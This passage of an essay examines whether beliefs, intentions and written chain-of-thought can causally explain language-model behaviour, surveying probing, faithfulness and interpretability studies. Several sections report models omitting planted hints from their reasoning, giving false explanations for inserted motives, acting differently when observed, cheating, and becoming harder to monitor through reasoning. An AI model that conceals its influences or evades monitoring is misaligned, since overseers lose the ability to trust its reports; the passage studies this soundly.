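"It predicted that move because it represented e4 as white" is therefore a causal explanation, since changing the representation changes the predicted move. Exactly what the model represents is less clear. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simpler probe could read the board if it sorted tiles into the current player's and the opponent's, instead of black and white. "There is a white tile on e4" may be a researcher's translation of something closer to "the tile on e4 is the current player's".

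One can also read too much into the result. Other researchers have suggested that Othello-GPT uses thousands of special-case rules to get from the board to its moves, so it may not know the rules of Othello the way a person does. There is also no sign that it wants to win, because it learned only to continue lists of moves.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we could attribute beliefs to a system without looking inside it. To take the intentional stance is to treat something as having beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) summarises Dennett's view, a little crudely, as the claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy usefully explains has beliefs and desires. Dennett held that the strategy works because it picks out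 "real patterns" that other descriptions miss, and he denied that it made beliefs convenient fictions.

Jerry Fodor held instead that beliefs are internal states with a definite structure that cause behaviour. On his view, a system could behave just as if it had beliefs without having any.

Successful prediction is not enough for a causal explanation, since a barometer predicts storms without causing them. But someone who takes the intentional stance can also intervene, by giving a system new information and checking whether it acts as it would if it believed that information. This also helps answer the objection that beliefs are inferred from the same behaviour they are meant to explain, because the test uses behaviour that the original attribution was not based on.

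AI agents that write software seem to suit Dennett's approach. They break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say they believe things about the code and want to meet the user's specification. However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user sets the goal and that many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

They consider instability a more serious problem. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to explain the behaviour by one set of goals. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. Either could be true, but both make it hard to refute claims about the model's beliefs and goals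 from behaviour alone, since any inconsistency could be explained as a new agent or a lie. Evidence from inside the model could help decide between them.

### Four conditions for belief

There are well-established ways to measure a person's beliefs. One is to ask for a probability x that some claim is true, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who really gives the claim probability p expects to earn most by answering x = p, so honesty pays. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and edit its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, something that marks a sentence as true or false and affects what the model does next. They set four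 conditions for calling it belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** It should usually be right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right, because true beliefs are supposed to explain the model's success.
- **Coherence.** It should be logically consistent and survive rewording. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also handle combinations of sentences.
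- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use it to decide what to output, in the way a believer would.

All four criteria come in degrees, and none is enough alone. On a list of well-known facts, a representation that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be nearly as accurate as one that tracks "this is true". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers, because they know, for example, that the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either odd or even. However, a consistent set of falsehoods would also pass. Use is difficult to test because a belief's effects depend on the believer's goals. For example, true beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but the two say different things.

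### The search for a truth direction

To look for a representation of truth, researchers usually train a probe:

1. They collect statements whose truth is settled, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and label each one true or false.
2. They run the model on each statement and save an activation x from one layer, often at the last token.
3. They adjust the probe's own numbers, w and b, until w·x + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The model's weights stay fixed, and the probe never sees the text.
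4. They test the probe on statements that they did not use to train it.

If the probe succeeds, w gives a "truth direction". The further an activation lies along this direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the statement as true.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with more complex probes, but their data contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of guessing. This happened even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes had not learned to detect truth in general.

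Later researchers fixed much of this. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a clear truth direction in sufficiently large models and could use it to change whether a model treated a statement as true. Lennart Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two directions: t_G, which separates true from false statements of every kind, and t_P, which depends on whether the statement contains a "not".

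A simplified version shows how two directions could mislead a probe. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose truth shifts the activation by τ(t_G + t_P) in a plain statement and by τ(t_G − t_P) in a negated one. A probe trained only on plain statements learns the direction t_G + t_P. Its score on a negated statement is then

τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

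If the two directions are equally strong, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If t_P is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. A probe that uses only t_G would classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly, as long as the two directions are at right angles.

Friedman and Duede doubt that a pair of directions resembles human belief. This objection seems weak, since nobody knows whether the brain stores truth in a more unified way. Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to read, and they say that better methods could meet the condition even if the representation is complicated. The limited evidence about when models use these directions is a bigger problem. Marks and Tegmark asked models outright whether statements were true, and a model might use a truth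 direction to answer that question but not to write code or give advice.

### Desires, intentions and the planned rhyme

There is less evidence about desires than about beliefs. To train a probe for belief, researchers need to know which statements are true. To train one for desire, they would need to know what the model wants, which is what they are trying to find out. For this reason, Chalmers doubts that probing extends easily to goals.

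Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of its couplet, and these features are a better candidate for intentions. On a standard account, an intention tends to bring about what it represents, can concern a later event, and can leave details open. The philosopher Iwan Williams thinks such features plausibly meet these conditions. But an intention also involves commitment, so someone who has decided normally stops weighing the alternatives, whereas a rhyme that a model did not use could still influence how it wrote the line. Williams concluded that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

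Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a Plan B in mind and let it shape how they carry out Plan A. Someone driving to a restaurant that might be full may choose a route that passes another one. On this view, the second rhyme's influence is compatible with a commitment to the first.

The reply shows that the model could have an intention despite the second rhyme, but gives no evidence that it does. A person with a backup plan switches to it only if the first plan fails. Haiku's switch to "habit" after researchers suppressed "rabbit" fits this pattern, but would also occur if the two rhymes were competing on equal terms. To test for commitment, researchers could make the second rhyme slightly more attractive after the model had begun the line, and see whether the model kept to the first. If the feature is an intention, we should expect some resistance to switching, but describing it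 as an early influence on the last word gives us no reason to expect either result.

### Believing and accepting

Friedman and Duede's main objection to probes concerns the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A cook who is almost sure that some wild mushrooms are safe may still treat them as poisonous when guests are coming to dinner. The cook's belief depends on the evidence and stays the same across situations, but what the cook accepts depends on what is at stake.

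An internal state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. It could be mostly accurate and fairly coherent, apply to many subjects, and guide behaviour. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences would detect acceptance just as well as it would detect belief, because the stakes do not vary across the list. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe a system's behaviour across many contexts, changing the evidence in some and the practical stakes in others. Their ecological critique is that examining an internal state in isolation does not show what role it plays in the varied surroundings where the system acts.

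They recommend varying a model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can draw on. As an example, they describe work by Geng and colleagues, who asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models' answers and choices both shifted after they had debated the issue or read about it.

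The experiment helps anyone deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation, but it doesn't separate belief from acceptance either. The models' beliefs may have changed, or the models may have accepted a position for that conversation only. Friedman and Duede themselves say that one can state the results without mentioning beliefs.

Researchers could also use a probe to distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose they give a model the same evidence about a mushroom twice, once for a photo caption and once for a dinner. If the model's advice becomes more cautious for the dinner but the probe's reading for "this mushroom is safe" stays the same, the probe is tracking something like belief. If the reading changes with the stakes, the probe is tracking something like acceptance. Friedman and Duede's objection therefore holds against probes tested on fixed lists of facts, but not against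 probing in general. They grant that designing suitable data for this test would be a research project in itself.

### The electric fish

The critique is modelled on one from neuroscience. Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that their field focused too much on neural circuits and needed careful studies of behaviour to know what the circuits were for. They doubted, for example, that anyone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover flight.

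Their more detailed example is a kind of fish that finds objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each changes its signal so that the signals don't interfere. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only when they observed the fish hunting that signals over the whole body mostly come from other fish, while prey disturb a small part of the field. They then applied signals to small areas of the body and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

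Friedman and Duede infer that research on language models should also begin with behaviour. The example supports their view of how to choose experiments, which mechanists such as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues already share. But the researchers only learned which signals to apply by watching the fish hunt. They still had to look inside the fish to find the filter, so the example does not show that behaviour can replace internal evidence.

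Defenders of examining internal mechanisms also reply that behaviour can mislead. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, uses race in its recommendations and gives other reasons for them. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may also behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Adding more test contexts helps only if the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

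Shevlin offers a different defence, treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others in reasoning. Some human states are also hard to classify. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, yet often fail to draw obvious conclusions, such as that someone must have arranged the replacement. If belief comes in degrees, researchers can measure how a model's state behaves on each dimension without first deciding whether it is "really" a belief. However, they can then predict little from "the model believes it" until someone specifies the dimensions.

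### Which claims need mental terms

Many causal claims about models do not need mental terms, while others lose their point without them.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Suppressing a feature changed the last word of the couplet | Only activations and outputs |
| Models change their answers after a long debate | Only prompts and outputs |
| Othello-GPT predicted that move because it had the wrong colour for e4 | A representation, which can be mistaken, but no belief or desire |
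| The model knew the statement was false and made it anyway | Something close to belief, separate from what the model says |

The last claim matters because a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same words. They differ in whether the speaker believes them, so a description of the output alone omits the difference.

Critics of mental explanations ask for a prediction that a list of activations would not suggest. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations can provide one. Suppose a user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a $50 record player or a similar one at $75. If researchers edit the model's activations so that it treats "75 is bigger than 50" as false, it should recommend the $75 one as the cheaper. If the user instead wants to spend as much as possible, the same edit should lead the model to recommend the $50 one. Anyone who thinks of the edit as a change of belief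 would expect this reversal, because the effect of a belief depends on the goal. The full calculation would also predict the reversal, but would not show why the two cases belong together. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, and defends mental terms because they give reasons and generalisations that people can understand.

Chalmers also offers a way to avoid some arguments over the word "belief". One can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal without claiming that it has a mind. Chalmers calls such states generalised propositional attitudes. By this weaker standard, the explanation "the model refused because it took the balloon question for a dangerous one" needs only a representation of danger that affects the refusal. Before calling that representation a belief, one would also expect it to weaken when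 the user explains that the balloon is for a child's party, and to affect other behaviour, such as making the model warn a third person about the balloon.

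## The reasoning a model writes before its answer

Models often put beliefs and goals into words themselves. In the balloon example, the model stated its reason after the apology, so the statement could not have caused the refusal. But many current models write out their reasoning, often called chain of thought, before they answer, so this reasoning could be a cause of the answer.

Written reasoning provides a good argument for the view that outputs can explain behaviour. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model computes its answer from its own reasoning as well as from the question. Some answers may be impossible without that reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row while producing one token. If a task needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and use it later. The written reasoning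 is then part of the calculation, whereas a person's remarks while thinking aloud might play no part in solving the problem.

Still, text can affect an answer without correctly reporting what caused it. Suppose a user mentions that a professor favours option B, and the model then writes plausible arguments for B and chooses it. The arguments may well have pushed the model towards B, but they leave out the professor's opinion, which may be why the model wrote them. Conversely, a model could write an accurate account of a calculation it had already finished, even if deleting that account made no difference to the answer. Experiments therefore have to test separately whether the text affects the answer and whether it is an accurate report.

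### Two routes from prompt to answer

The prompt can affect the answer through the reasoning, or directly, because the model still has access to the prompt when it answers.

```
prompt ───> written reasoning ───> answer
   |                                 ^
   └─────────────────────────────────┘
```

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) use these routes to define three properties. Here P is the prompt, C is the reasoning and A is the answer.

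- The reasoning is necessary if changing it, with the prompt held fixed, changes the answer.
- It is sufficient if the reasoning alone is enough to predict the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures uncertainty.
- It is complete if the prompt adds almost nothing to such a prediction. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I measures the extra information that P gives about A.

A model's written reasoning can easily be sufficient to predict its answer, but that is little evidence that the reasoning caused the answer. Reasoning that ends with "so it must be B" predicts B even if the answer was already determined before the model wrote any reasoning. The reasoning is a cause only if it was necessary for the answer, and testing that requires an intervention on the reasoning.

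Jia and colleagues block the model's access to either the prompt or the reasoning when it answers, and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers change. This does not fully separate the prompt's influence from that of the reasoning, because the model had access to the prompt when it computed its activations for the reasoning. Those activations may therefore carry information from the prompt that the written reasoning does not.

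Jia and colleagues also compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Yet cutting off access to the reasoning affected Qwen3-8B's answers less. They conclude that this measure of necessity is unreliable. The result might also mean that reasoning can acknowledge a hint without being necessary for the answer, since a model can mention the hint and still take the answer straight from the prompt.

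### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Planting hints in prompts is the standard test of whether a model's written reasoning accurately reports how it reached its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These changed models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

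In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. By type of hint, it was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% for those saying that the model had given this answer before.

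These higher figures do not establish progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, but Young attributes the difference from 39% partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledging them. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a different method gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%.

If a model's reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, the reasoning is an incomplete report, but the omission doesn't show how the hint influenced the answer. The hint may have affected the answer directly, or it may have slanted the reasoning, which then led to the answer. In the second case, the reasoning would still be a cause, editing it would still change the answer, and a reader would be wrong only about where the argument came from.

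Models mentioned the hint much less often in their final replies than in their reasoning. Using a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who sees only the reply may therefore miss a cause that the model had written down in its reasoning.

### Changing a step

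Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The effect on answers varied greatly between tasks, and on many tasks larger models depended less on their reasoning.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. They might, for example, change a 2 to a 7 in the solution to a word problem. If the model continues with the 7 and gets a wrong answer, the altered step affected the result. Gemma-2-9B did this in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions in many subjects, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning puzzles. Its ordinary accuracy on these tasks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the written steps mattered more where the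 model was less accurate.

Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems but sentences in the others, which was a possible confound, so they tried the missing combinations. Altered sentences misled the model in only 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on the hardest arithmetic. Difficulty seems to matter much more than the kind of alteration.

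Their results are less informative when the model still gets the right answer, because an edit that makes no difference does not prove that the original step did nothing. The model may never have used the written steps, or it may have relied on them until it detected a conflict between the edited step and the question. Jia and Mu tried to separate these cases with an AI judge, but the share it classed as silently ignoring the change ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions. The indirect object circuit raised a similar problem, since other heads took over when researchers removed the name movers.

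### Tasks that need written steps

Defenders of written reasoning reply that many of these tests use questions the model could answer without writing anything. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues argued that when a model can't do a task without written reasoning, it struggles to hide its intentions from someone monitoring that reasoning. If they are right, written reasoning should affect the answer most when the model can't reach the answer without it.

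Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this prediction with a puzzle in which every correct step is known. Boxes 1 to 4 hold the letters A to D, and the model has to track a series of swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. Xin replaces one written arrangement with a different one and lets the model continue. A short example shows what can happen:

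| | Correct steps | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | C A B D (inserted by Xin) |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | C B A D |

If the model answers C B A D, it has calculated from the edited line. Copying that line would have given C A B D, and working from the original question would have given B C A D.

The largest model tested, Qwen3-14B, followed the edit in 97% of cases before its final stages of training and in nearly 100% after them. When Xin told models to answer without writing steps, even capable models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. With written steps, Qwen3-14B got nearly every problem right, even with 24 swaps. The written arrangements therefore helped cause the answer, and were good evidence of how the model reached it, since it had no hidden method that worked as well.

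The smallest Qwen3 models followed the edit only 16–18% of the time, mainly because they could not reliably track the boxes. This helps reconcile the result with Lanham and colleagues' finding. A larger model may need its written steps less on tasks it can do without them, but it uses them more reliably on tasks that require them.

Something similar may happen when a model has to recall a fact. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that a model depends more on its reasoning when it knows less about the subject, and reports that faithfulness is higher in languages with less training data. Reliance on reasoning also varies between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how often removing a reasoning step changed the answer. When a review contained conflicting opinions, removing a step changed the answer in 28–35% of cases for three of the models. For a fourth, MiniMax-M2.5,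 the figure was at least 66% on every task and reached 100% even on reviews with a single clear opinion.

The reply also gets weaker as models need fewer written steps. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". OpenAI also reported a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning. Google said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Xin's models had at most 14 billion weights, so the newest models may not need written reasoning for a task that required it of Xin's. Researchers can check this by asking a model to answer immediately and measuring how much worse it does.

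### Reasoning inserted by the experimenter

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a motive into models' reasoning, rather than changing a calculation as in the box puzzle. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose 50 requests for which nearly every list included a certain item, such as Einstein. They then added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that it should leave this item out. Some versions gave a fairly plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

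| Model | Lists with the item, no insertion | With extreme reason | With plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The insertion clearly caused the omission, but the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The rates of admission are lower bounds, because Hao and colleagues counted an answer only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

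Hao and colleagues describe this as models concealing what influenced them. "Concealing" implies that the model could identify the influence and withheld it, and whether it did is a question about self-reports. The result is more favourable to written reasoning than the paper's title suggests, because the reasoning plainly stated why Einstein was missing. The model gave the false account after its answer, in reply to a new question.

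But the experiment shows only that text in this position can control an answer. An explicit order to leave Einstein out is much more forceful than most of what models write, so its effect reveals little about the influence of ordinary reasoning. Similarly, setting a feature to six times its normal strength reveals little about that feature's usual role.

### When the model has settled on its answer

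Reasoning can also affect the model's answer up to some point and have no effect after it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. They used only cases in which reasoning had made the model considerably more confident in its answer.

Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence instead of growing steadily. In one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma-4-26B reached this sentence after 13–23% of its reasoning, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. Afterwards, the models often wrote as if they were still unsure and rechecking their work, but the answer they would have given stayed the same.

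Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a set of competition problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered 20% of those after it. They call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no effect. This seems too strong, because altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison is also uneven, since they deleted the later text when they altered the earlier numbers but kept the earlier text intact when they altered the later ones.

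Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to use activations to find when a model settles on its answer. After each step, they estimated the probability that the model's layers gave to the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the internal estimate and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps. Most mismatches came after the internal estimate had stabilised, while the model was still writing. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged. However, the measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one.

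One of their results seems to conflict with the defence based on difficult tasks. Across 35 combinations of model and task, the timing of text and activations tended to match less well where reasoning improved accuracy more (r = −0.42). The link is weak, because it depends heavily on one planning task and a second statistical test did not confirm it. It also concerns only timing. A model may need its first ten steps to find the answer and then write thirty more, and those first ten still matter to the causal explanation. A reader who wrongly believes the model was undecided at step thirty may still be right about what produced the answer.

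### Judging which steps mattered

If only some of the text affects the answer, a reader needs to know which parts. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by having a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each step and counting how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

importance = (share reaching the answer with the step) − (share reaching it without the step).

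In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which did not change its chance of reaching the final answer. Much later it wrote, in almost the same style, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That sentence raised the chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

Like the earlier sentence, most steps made little lasting difference. In the responses that Du and colleagues used to test judges, only about 2% of steps made a lasting difference of more than ten percentage points. AI judges that read the text picked out these steps better than chance, but on the study's measure even the best judge got only a ninth of the highest score the data allowed. Models trained for this task did well on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. On correct reasoning, however, at most 16% of the steps they were most confident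 about were important in the main test. People who read a correct solution and pick out the decisive step are therefore probably often wrong.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can miss steps the model needs. If a model always works out a logical expression correctly, every completion reaches the same answer, so each step scores zero even if the model could not have reached the answer without it. Their test of hints has the same limitation. Without a hint, 58% of a small model's responses to moral dilemmas contained at least one important step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The hint had mostly determined which answer the reasoning would reach, but the model may still have needed to write some reasoning to get there.

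Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, come closer to measuring dependence within a single run. They remove each sentence of the reasoning in turn and calculate how much less likely every later sentence becomes, which gives a map of which steps led to which. But removing one sentence at a time can miss a cause if the model has written the same result twice.

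### Right answers with wrong steps

Written reasoning can be invalid even when it ends in a correct answer, which people often take as a reason to trust it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check line by line. They trained a small model only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. In about half of these cases, the arithmetic was correct and the error could be found only by comparing the reasoning with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. Such a step can still give the right number if the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one.

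They also trained models on damaged solutions. In one version, they scrambled the words at the start of each solution, so the model learned to write gibberish followed by a few proper sentences. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that wrote no steps, but none of its solutions passed the check. Text can therefore help a model reach the right answer even if a reader couldn't follow it as an argument.

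As Puduppully and colleagues say, this isn't a test of faithfulness, because bad reasoning can be an accurate report of a bad calculation. Their models were also tiny by current standards. But the results show that a correct answer and fluent steps, a common reason for trusting the reasoning, don't establish that the steps lead to the answer.

### What written reasoning can explain

Written reasoning works best as a causal explanation when a task requires a chain of intermediate results and the model fails without writing them down. A reader can then often say correctly that the model gave an answer because it wrote a particular result, and can check this by changing that result. Written reasoning is least useful for explaining quick judgements, familiar facts and choices that a hint or a preference could settle at once. How well it supports an explanation also depends on what the explanation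 claims.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model used this intermediate result | Changing the result changes the answer to match, and the model does badly without written steps |
| The model chose B for the reasons it wrote | Changing those reasons, with the prompt held fixed, changes the choice |
| The model was still undecided at this step | Making it answer at that step gives varied or different answers |
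| Nothing else influenced the model | Reading the text cannot support this. Researchers have to vary the prompt and see what the reasoning leaves out |

A model's stated reason may be true but have only a minor effect on its behaviour. Vaid's agents often said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted, but removing the "accepted" labels reduced cheating only slightly.

Suppose a model responds to the balloon question by writing "this may involve explosives, so I should decline" and then refuses. A researcher could replace that sentence with "this is about a party decoration" and let the model continue. If it now gives instructions, the original sentence was a cause of the refusal. The researcher could also keep the original sentence and change "blow up" to "inflate" in the question. If the model then helps despite what it wrote, the question's wording was affecting the refusal in a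 way that the written reason leaves out.

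## Whether an intervention singles out one mechanism

Suppose a researcher edits a written sentence or an activation in the balloon run, and the model gives instructions instead of an apology. The edit made a difference, so on the interventionist account the researcher has found a cause. Saying that the edited part is the mechanism of refusal is a further claim, and critics of internal explanations think researchers often make it without enough evidence.

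Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. In a simulation of the chip, they removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were needed for only one game, so a careless researcher could have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

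Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time in a simulated chip that ran three video games, and found some that only Donkey Kong needed in order to start. None of these transistors is specialised for Donkey Kong. Each helps with some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and its effect on the three games is a poor guide to its effect on a fourth. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. People who study language models can get closer to that condition by using very narrow prompts, but they have no engineer's diagram of the model to check their conclusions against.

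### Two circuits for one function

The Donkey Kong transistor is a mistake about what one part does. A researcher can also have a full account of a mechanism, with every part and step, and find that a different account fits the evidence equally well. The function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, provides a small example. Here are two circuits that compute it:

- Circuit 1 computes P = (A or B) and Q = (A and B). It outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0.
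- Circuit 2 computes P = (A and not B) and Q = (B and not A). It outputs 1 if either of them is 1.

| A, B | P, Q in circuit 1 | P, Q in circuit 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the circuits apart, so the circuits belong to one equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence does not distinguish. The evidence identifies the answer to a question if every hypothesis in the class implies the same answer. The four outputs therefore identify the function as XOR, but not whether the device computes "A or B" as an intermediate step.

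What belongs in the class depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, a swap can tell the two circuits apart. If we save P from a run on (1, 0) and insert it into a run on (1, 1), circuit 1 still outputs 0, but circuit 2 now outputs 1. Inserting P from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0) doesn't help, because both circuits change their output from 1 to 0. A researcher who tried only this swap would have changed the behaviour by changing P, but still wouldn't know which circuit had produced it.

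The example also assumes that we know where the device stores P. In a trained network, researchers have to find where it is stored and decide which activations count as a 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. The unit computes "A or B" if anything above 0.5 counts as a 1, but "A and B" if the threshold is 1.5.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that such choices allow. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was deleted. For each circuit, they found on average about 536 ways to read its units as logic gates consistently with the activations, making 45,543 explanations in all. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network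 for places that passed every swap test. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation, and preferring the simplest didn't narrow them to one either.

These networks may have allowed many explanations because they had far more units than they needed. There is some support for this: when Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. A large language model uses the same weights for many tasks, so it may have less spare capacity. But nobody has shown this, and Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in only the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten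 0s from 1s.

### Searches that can create what they find

Researchers often use a program to search for the direction in a model's activations that has the biggest effect when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can return a direction that the model does not normally use. Its example is a tiny network that takes in a number x, computes three hidden values, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. In normal use h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, so the output is x. Only h₃ affects the output in normal use, because h₁ is not connected to the output and h₂ is always 0.

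| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ patched from the run on 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from the run on 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

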